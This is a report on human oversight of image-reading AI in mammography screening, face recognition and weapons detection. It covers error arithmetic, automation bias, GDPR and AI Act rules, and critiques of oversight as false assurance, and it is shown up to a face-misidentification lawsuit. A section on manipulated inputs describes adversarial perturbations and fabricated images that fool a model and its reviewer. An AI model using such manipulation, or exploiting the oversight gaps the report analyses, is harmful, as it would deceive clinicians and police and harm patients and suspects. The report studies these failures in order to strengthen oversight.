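# Human oversight of high-stakes decisions by AI that reads images: what it protects against, what it costs and how it fails

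## What it means for a person to oversee an AI that reads images

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Much of the debate about it now concerns vision-capable AI, which takes images or video as input, alone or with text. Hospitals use these systems to look for disease on scans, police forces to match faces, and security companies to spot weapons on camera feeds. The reviewer is the person who checks the output, such as a radiologist, a police officer or a guard.

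In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). If either sees something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites could read the images in software called Vara MG, which scores every examination for signs of cancer. The radiologist reads the images first. If the radiologist finds nothing but the software's score is very high, the software shows an alert and marks the suspect area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert.

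In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) counted how often radiologists accepted the software's alerts. At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women, and the alert appeared in 2,233 of those examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. When the study came out, nobody knew how many of those rejections were right, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up. The software also tags examinations with very low scores as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among those. The AI-supported group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group, although radiologists chose when to use the software. Some of the researchers also work for the company that sells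 it.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that screening detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography, reported both. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the trial's abstract, reproduced by Institut national du cancer (2026). If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, which is close to the German rate, screening with AI at these rates would miss about 12 of the 60 and raise a false alarm for about 149 healthy women.

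### Approving, monitoring and reviewing in aggregate

The German radiologists are humans in the loop in the strict sense that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute use the phrase more loosely in *Humans in the loop*, applying it to any process or design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" may therefore be promising much less than a check of every case.

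With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Some hospitals, for example, let AI reorder the queue of scans awaiting a radiologist, and no one has to approve each change. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites one deployment that used AI to move urgent chest scans forward. For patients with a clot in the lung, the average time to a finished report fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A radiologist still makes the diagnosis, so a hospital can have a human on the loop for one step and in the loop for the next.

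People can also review results in aggregate, weeks or months after the individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient, from two slower layers. In systemic oversight, a developer might watch for drift, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change, and retrain the model. In compliance oversight, a hospital officer might use patients' reports to demand that retraining. The German study had similar oversight, with the vendor monitoring the software's predictions throughout.

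Aggregate review can expose faults that no single image reveals. A model that misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients will look fine to a radiologist who sees its misses one at a time and months apart. But aggregate review comes too late for the patients whose cases it draws on, so Gaube and colleagues treat the layers as complements. A radiologist who overrides a wrong output is also supposed to report the pattern upward.

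### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They divide the work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, a reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer must be able to act, and a useful action must be available at that moment. In practice, meeting these conditions requires evidence, time, competence and authority.

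Evidence is something the overseer can check the AI's output against. A radiologist has the mammogram and can form an opinion without the software. A guard who receives the words "weapon detected" with no picture can only obey or ignore the message.

Time is easier to measure. In the German study, the median reading took 16 seconds for examinations that the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those that set off the alert. The short readings may be a sensible use of scarce specialists' time, or they may be too short to find the rare cancer that the software has tagged as normal. The times alone don't show which. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put people under much more time pressure, though with written exams instead of images. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of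 two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Competence covers knowledge of the subject and of how the AI tends to fail. A good radiologist may know the subject but not how the AI fails. Authority is the power to override the output or stop the system, and the freedom to use that power. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, which discourages reviewers from using the power they formally have. An earlier account by Sterz and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues summarise, adds that an effective overseer needs self-control, which tiredness weakens, and the intention to do the job properly.

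Regulators have begun to ask for these conditions explicitly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, published a checklist on human intervention in May 2026. EDPS (2026) asks for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the checklist, writes that organisations commonly document that a person remains in the loop but in practice leave that person short of time and information. This report discusses the legal requirements, chiefly Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, with the case for requiring a human decision.

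### How reliable the models are

The value of a reviewer depends on how often the AI is wrong. For general-purpose models, the best current evidence on simple tasks comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The questions come in families of four close variants, and under a stricter score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on repeated attempts. By that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

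Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the exam's 544 questions include an image. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

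The gap between the two scores matters for oversight because it helps show whether a model's errors are random or clustered. If a model erred at random on 3% of answers, it would get all eight answers right across two attempts at each of four variants only about 78% of the time. The leading models do better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster on particular questions. This clustering helps a reviewer who knows where the errors tend to occur, but it can mislead one who has watched the model succeed on a hundred easy images and assumes that the next will be the same.

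These results do not give an error rate for a cancer detector or a face-matching system. Kelly and colleagues tested everyday scenes and built their questions from ones that at least one model had already failed. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected even more severely for *HumanSightBench*, keeping only visual questions that three people had independently answered correctly and then removing those that were easy for models. On the 2,876 that remained, the best of eight models solved 65.6% within three tries, and none solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Those scores show that a model can fail where an ordinary adult would not, but not how often it does so in daily use. Vara MG, by contrast, is a specialised product trained for one task on more than two million mammography images. A hospital or police force therefore has to measure the error rate of its own system on its own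 images.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can correct the AI's errors and can also introduce new ones. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. A wrong override is a correct AI output that the reviewer changes to a wrong one. If the AI's error rate is *e*, the catch rate *c* and the rate of wrong overrides among correct outputs *o*, then the error left after review is:

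*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The errors that remain after review are the AI's errors that the reviewer misses and the new ones that the reviewer adds by overriding correct outputs. In an invented example, an AI is wrong on 5% of images, and its reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 images, the AI gets 500 wrong, of which the reviewer corrects 300 and misses 200. The reviewer also introduces errors in 190 of the 9,500 images that the AI got right. The total after review is 390 errors, or 3.9% of images, so review reduces the number of errors by only 22%, even though the reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors.

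Review increases the total number of errors when it adds more than it corrects, which happens when *o* exceeds *ec*/(1 − *e*). In this example the break-even point is about 3.2%. It changes with *e* and *c*, as these invented cases show.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error after review | Break-even wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
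| 5% | 60% | 4% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The reviewer is equally good in the top and bottom rows, but the AI is better in the bottom row, and there the reviewer more than doubles the AI's error rate.

Real reviewers do not have a fixed catch rate, either. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined false matches by commercial face-recognition algorithms, where the software declares two different people to be the same. Even untrained reviewers detected many of them. When the researchers set the software to its strictest matching threshold, it made fewer false matches, but the share that people detected fell by more than half. This is plausibly because the remaining false matches involve people who really do look alike. A buyer who lowers *e* by tightening the settings cannot assume that *c* will stay the same.

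Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself, lowers the catch rate, *c*. Experiments on radiologists and others have tried to measure by how much. The German system shows its alert only after the radiologist has read the images, and Eisemann and colleagues say that this order limits the bias. They also concede that the normal tag, which is visible beforehand, may exploit it. The opposite failing, algorithmic aversion, is distrust of the machine even when it is right, and it raises *o*.

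The formula counts every error as equally bad, which is a serious limitation in medicine. Among the German examinations with a normal tag, radiologists' concerns led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Under the formula, the radiologists corrected 20 errors and added 1,885 needless recalls, so their review appears to do far more harm than good. A woman whose cancer they found would weigh those errors differently. Before anyone can say whether a reviewer helps, someone has to make a value judgement about how many needless recalls one early diagnosis is worth.

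### Mistakes and manipulations

The errors discussed so far occur when the AI misreads a genuine image. A manipulated input is an image that someone has deliberately changed or fabricated to mislead the AI, the person or both. Gaube and colleagues include spotting such manipulation among an overseer's tasks. How feasible that is depends on whom the image deceives.

Some manipulations mislead only the model. The main example is the adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that a person hardly notices but that alters the model's output. A radiologist might then see an ordinary scan of a healthy lung beside a report of a tumour. The image is still sound evidence, so a reviewer who examines it independently has a fair chance of noticing that the report does not match it, and a much better chance than a reviewer who relies on the report.

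Other manipulations mislead people as well as models. An altered scan may show a convincing tumour that the patient does not have, or someone may submit a synthetic image, one generated wholly by AI, as a real photograph of a rash. The model and the reviewer can then agree and both be wrong. Looking more closely at the image may not help, so the reviewer may need other evidence, such as a record of where the file came from or a new examination of the patient.

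An attacker also chooses the cases, so the average rates in the formula no longer apply. Suppose that manipulation makes the AI wrong on half of a targeted set of images, and that the reviewer still wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 21% of the set ends up wrong. If the images also deceive people and the catch rate drops to 10%, 46% ends up wrong. These numbers are again invented, but they show why a reviewer's record on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to performance under attack.

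### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what to require. Some hold that a person must make or approve every high-stakes decision. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, for example, insists that the radiologist keep the final authority to validate or override the AI. Others think human sign-off gives false assurance in many of the places that rely on it. EDPS (2025) warns that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Advocates of selective review would send only some cases to a person, usually those where the AI is unsure or the stakes are high, and let the system decide the rest.

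## The case for requiring a human decision

The World Health Organization (WHO) holds in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. Many medical researchers agree. In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies from 2018 to mid-2025 and concluded that clinicians working with AI do better than either alone. They did not pool the studies' results or extract the data in a standard way, so their conclusion is more an informed reading of the literature than a measurement.

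Supporters of requiring a human decision make four main arguments: people and models fail on different images, a person knows things that the image does not show, someone must answer for the decision, and a machine should not make certain decisions about people. Only some of these arguments depend on the reviewer being good at catching the AI's errors.

### People and models fail on different images

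A radiologist learns to read scans over years of studying anatomy and seeing patients, while a model learns from labelled images, so different things can mislead them. A person may therefore catch some of the model's errors, even if the person makes more errors overall.

The German screening programme provides some support for requiring a human decision. Radiologists found cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and the software's alerts led to diagnoses after a radiologist had found nothing. The number of those diagnoses may overstate how much the alerts helped, because a second radiologist also read each woman's images and might have found the cancer without an alert.

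How much a second reader adds depends on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 2% of cancers. If the radiologist misses every cancer that the AI misses, both miss 10%, and the review has rescued nobody. For miss rates *a* and *b* and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both miss is:

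*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If the correlation between the AI's misses and the radiologist's is 0.3, 5.6% of cancers are missed by both. The radiologist misses 20% of cancers overall in all three cases, but catches 80%, 44% or none of the cancers the AI misses. A hospital that knows only its radiologists' overall miss rate can't tell which of these catch rates applies.

The extra detection also brings more false alarms. If the AI and the radiologist each wrongly suspect 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent, a programme that recalls everyone either one suspects would recall nearly 10% of healthy women. The German programme's conference of radiologists can dismiss some of these false alarms before the women are recalled.

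This argument holds only if the reviewer is accurate on the images that the AI gets wrong and forms a separate opinion. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first and relies on it will repeat its mistakes, even those the radiologist would not have made alone. Only experiments that measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors can show whether reviewers meet these conditions.

### What the image leaves out

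Olawade and colleagues stress that clinicians can use their experience and knowledge of the particular patient to override a recommendation. With such knowledge, a radiologist can improve on the software's answer without being better at reading the image. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that software puts the chance that a spot on a lung scan is cancer at 30%, based on that scan alone. The radiologist opens a scan from five years earlier and finds the same spot, unchanged. If half of all harmless spots of this kind stay unchanged for that long, but only 1% of cancers do, the chance of cancer drops below 1%.

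The same applies to face matching. A match indicates that two faces look alike, but an officer can also find out whether the suspect was at work, abroad or in prison at the time of the crime. An alibi can rule out a suspect even when the software reports a strong match and everyone who compares the photographs agrees with it.

The reviewer can therefore be worse than the AI at reading images and still be useful, as long as they have the extra information and look at it. Often they don't have it or don't look at it. A guard watching a camera feed may know no more about the person on screen than the software does, and a radiologist who spends 16 seconds on an examination has little time for the patient's history. Police have arrested the wrong people after face matches despite policies that called for further investigation.

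Developers can also give a model some of this context. A system that takes text along with images can compare earlier scans and read a patient's notes, which weakens the argument for requiring a human decision when the relevant facts are already on file. The argument remains stronger when the decision depends on facts that nobody has recorded, such as what a patient mentions in the consulting room or what a suspect tells an officer about the day of the crime.

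### Someone to answer for the decision

A court can hold a doctor liable and a professional body can take away the doctor's licence, but neither can do this to a model. People harmed by a decision also need someone who can hear their objection and change the result. WHO's guidance recommends accountability and a way for people to question decisions based on algorithms and obtain redress.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law makes exceptions where a contract requires the automated decision, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human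 intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and to biometric data that identifies someone. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

A decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. European data-protection authorities say the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that almost always follows its software might be making automated decisions even though a doctor signs every report. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that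 organisations planning human oversight can look to the GDPR for guidance.

Reviewers can be answerable for a decision even if they don't read images well. A doctor who approves a wrong report, for example, is still responsible for it. Hearing an appeal takes somewhat more skill, because the person who hears it must be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. Some supporters add that people examine a case more carefully if they may have to defend their decision later. That is plausible, but it is a claim about accuracy and needs separate evidence.

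Accountability may not require a person to approve every case. The law can hold a hospital liable for its software's mistakes without a doctor's signature on each scan, and people can appeal a decision after it is made. But appeals can correct only the errors that someone notices. A man whom police wrongly arrest knows about the mistake, but a woman whose cancer the software missed may not find out for years. A check before the result goes out would help her much more than a right to appeal.

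### Decisions a machine should not make

The argument from dignity is that some decisions about a person require another person's judgement, however accurate the machine is. France's data-protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated profiling of their personality. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, applied similar reasoning to weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, arguing that a human being must make any decision to use lethal force and accept responsibility for each life lost.

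This argument holds even if the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. In one of the invented cases discussed earlier, review raised the error rate from 1% to 2.4%, so someone who would require a human decision there on grounds of dignity alone has to accept about 140 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. That may be reasonable in a criminal trial, but it is much harder to defend to a patient who wants to know whether a shadow is a tumour.

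The argument is therefore most persuasive for decisions that judge people or involve using force against them. Reading a scan is closer to taking a measurement, and few people feel degraded when a machine measures their blood pressure. Choosing a treatment is different because it depends on what the patient values. A reviewer who approves a decision without considering the individual does little for that person's dignity, even if the decision is correct.

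### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 14 deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The arrangements must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people who oversee it must be able to:

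- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The article qualifies all of these with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". For most systems it does not require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. It sets no minimum catch rate. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but that does not guarantee they will resist it. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

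Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so humans are in the loop in the strict sense.

The benefit of a second verifier again depends on how often both people make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false matches get past both. If both are fooled by the same close lookalikes, the figure stays near 20%. Requiring both to confirm also loses some correct matches. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them independently, 19% are lost. Lawmakers may accept that loss if they would rather let a suspect go than detain the wrong person.

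The two-person rule has a broad exception. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt, but only where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead someone to lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country. Exempt systems must still comply with the rest of Article 14. The two-person rule also doesn't cover camera systems that look for guns without identifying anyone.

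None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and its preamble cites delays in preparing the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

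A stand-alone system on the EU market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore run an older face-matching system until 2030 without the Act's two-person check.

The same regulation relaxed a duty relevant to reviewers' competence. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

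### How the FDA treats human review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not always require a human decision. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a developer can't avoid the FDA's rules simply by having a radiologist make the final reading.

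*Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, advises developers to consider how well the person and the AI perform together, not just how well the model performs alone. Under this advice, human review is part of the product and should be judged by its results.

In 2018 the FDA also authorised a system that doesn't need a clinician to interpret the image. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, and advises either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. The FDA reported that in a study of 900 patients, the program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. A specialist will examine the patients it refers, but those it wrongly clears have no such protection until their next screening.

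WHO gives more weight to human control for its own sake, but does not assume that control makes decisions accurate. In its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take both images and text, WHO warns that automation bias can lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have found.

### The United States and China on military decisions

The United States and China have also discussed requiring a human decision when militaries use AI. On 20 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. In the same interview, he also described a narrower agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters,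 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Under the broader version, a person would have a part in every decision to strike a target that AI had picked out from drone footage, while under the narrower one, a commander could approve an operation and leave the individual targets to the system. Neither version specifies whether "involved" means approving a decision or only monitoring it.

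China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

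An earlier agreement was narrower and better documented. *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Reuters, 2024) reports that a written White House statement in November 2024 said the two presidents had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary of their meeting included the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The 2026 agreement covers far more decisions if Bessent described it correctly, but China's published account does not confirm it.

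## The case that human sign-off gives false assurance

Critics of human oversight argue that a person's signature can make a risky AI system look safer than it is. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". Policymakers rarely cited evidence on whether people can do this work, and when they did, it was usually to express doubts.

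The argument has three steps. First, people cannot do the checking that the policies ask of them. Second, governments and hospitals accept systems they would otherwise refuse because they are promised that a person will check the results. Third, when one of those systems causes harm, the person who should have caught the mistake gets the blame. The third step could hold even if the first were false. Green thinks even an excellent reviewer would draw attention away from the people who chose the system.

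### Why checking is hard

An agency usually buys an algorithm because it does some task better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". Green adds that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making the prediction oneself.

Green finds a weakness in each kind of policy. An agency could meet the literal wording of a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything, although European authorities interpret the GDPR more strictly. Policies that give officials discretion to override an algorithm also let them introduce mistakes of their own. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants before trial when an algorithm had advised releasing them. Under policies that require meaningful involvement, reviewers are supposed to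 understand the algorithm and not depend on it. But in some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Green cites a study by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of London police officers using live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

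Much of the remaining evidence comes from risk scores, which predict what a defendant or a family will do. These results may not carry over to AI that reads images, because a radiologist can look at the scan, while nobody can tell whether a prediction is right by looking at the defendant. Green also mentions an exception, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. It is therefore too strong to say that reviewers in general cannot correct an algorithm's errors, but a hospital or police force still has no good reason to assume that its own reviewers can.

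*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) says regulators rely on a fragile assumption, that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. In its example, a doctor examining a patient's thyroid gland by ultrasound sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor defers to the tool, the patient may undergo a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

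Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, describing oversight in health care as more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. Both articles make arguments and report no experiments, so they explain why review might fail but don't establish how often it does.

### How a promised check lets weak systems in

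Green's second claim is about what happens before anyone reviews a case. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use the score if it may not change a sentence, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not remove the worry about errors that led the court to insist on discretion.

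A little arithmetic shows how much damage a false promise can do. Suppose that an agency will tolerate an error rate of *t* after review, and believes that its reviewers will catch a share *p* of the AI's errors. Leaving wrong overrides aside, it will accept any AI with an error rate up to *t*/(1 − *p*). If the reviewers' true catch rate is *c*, the error rate after review can then be as high as:

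*t*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*)

Suppose an agency tolerates errors in 1% of cases and expects its reviewers to catch 90% of the AI's mistakes. It will then accept an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewers catch only 30% of the mistakes, errors remain in 7% of cases. If the agency had expected no help from reviewers, it would have refused any AI that was wrong more than 1% of the time. The reviewers in this hypothetical case do catch some mistakes, but the public is worse off because the agency counted on them to catch more and so accepted a less accurate AI.

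This argument holds only if the promise of human review changes the agency's decision. An agency that would have bought the same system anyway loses nothing by adding reviewers who catch 30% of the errors. Green shows that courts, vendors and agencies defend algorithms by pointing to the people who oversee them, but it is much harder to show that they would have rejected the algorithms without that oversight.

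Detroit's police force is a plausible case. Its chief acknowledged that the force's face-recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, according to Green. At that rate an investigator has to reject 24 of every 25 matches, and it is hard to imagine a city letting such a system order arrests by itself. Leads that are mostly wrong may still be useful, as detectives know from public tip lines, provided someone checks each one before it affects anybody.

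In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a common way for lawmakers to end up in this position. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after an engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices that algorithms are rigid and people are flexible, and adds a person to supply the flexibility. But combining the two can also produce a system in which the person is slow, the algorithm is still rigid and each makes it harder to correct the other.

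The article lists nine possible roles for a person in the loop, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the system down and protecting jobs. One is the "stand-in", whose presence shows that somebody has done something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are currently stand-ins. The three say they disagree about whether machines should decide alone. They argue that a law should specify what the person is there to do, because someone who is good at hearing appeals may be useless at spotting a false match.

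### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator instead protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but chose to keep the reactor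 running. Early news coverage nonetheless concentrated on human error.

Crootof and colleagues describe a more recent military case, the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system let crew members transfer steering from one station to another without realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

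In a similar case, recounted in *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to footage from a shop. They held him overnight before showing him the pictures, and he told them that the man was someone else. The three companies behind the system blamed the police for investigating badly, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use poorly tested software, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

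Elish's comparison fits some reviewers better than others. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments and minutes to act, whereas a detective who receives a face match can spend a week finding out where the suspect was. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human oversight fails and concludes that the causes are often outside the human's control. The law should therefore assign responsibility according to what a particular arrangement allows the person to do. By that standard, blaming a guard who sees only the words "weapon detected" would be unfair, but blaming a detective who never checked an alibi would be much fairer.

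### How jurors judge radiologists who used AI

Blame can also affect how people review. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University's medical school, and colleagues have tested how jurors judge radiologists who missed something while working with AI. In one experiment, the radiologist read the images either once, with the AI's feedback already available, or twice, first alone and then with the AI. Bernstein explained in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that jurors were significantly more likely to side with the suing patient if the radiologist had read the images only once.

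In other experiments by the group, jurors held radiologists more liable for missing a problem that the AI had flagged than for missing one without using AI at all. Jurors became more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI when the researchers told them how often it was wrong. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume the AI is more accurate than it is.

These results give the thyroid doctor's dilemma some experimental support. A radiologist who rejects a correct alert can expect harsher judgement than one who never had the software, so accepting doubtful alerts is safer for the radiologist. Many of the accepted alerts will be false, so patients will have needless biopsies. Review then adds little, because the reviewer has a personal reason not to override the software.

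Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein describes a trade-off between time and liability. A second reading may also help patients, since his group found that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they had avoided when working alone. But the juror experiments measured blame, and a hospital could adopt double reading to protect itself in court without finding any more cancers. People judging a short description of a case may also decide differently from a jury that has heard weeks of expert testimony.

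### When a face match is only a lead

Police use of face recognition is a good test of the argument because many forces already require a human check. Their policies usually treat a match as only a lead and require other evidence before an arrest.

*Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal case in Kentucky, began with a policy of this kind. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence that was probably also fake. The teller refused and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer took a screenshot from the bank's security camera and ran it through face-recognition software. According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), which retells the complaint, the software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile.

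Two different names should have been a warning that at least one of the matches was wrong. Kilmer settled on Osorio, but the complaint does not explain why. Osorio's lawyers say that he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that their head shapes, features and haircuts were visibly different. They also say that Kilmer did nothing further to confirm the match. The Florence police department's own policy treated face recognition as a source of leads and barred officers from using it alone to establish a suspect's identity.

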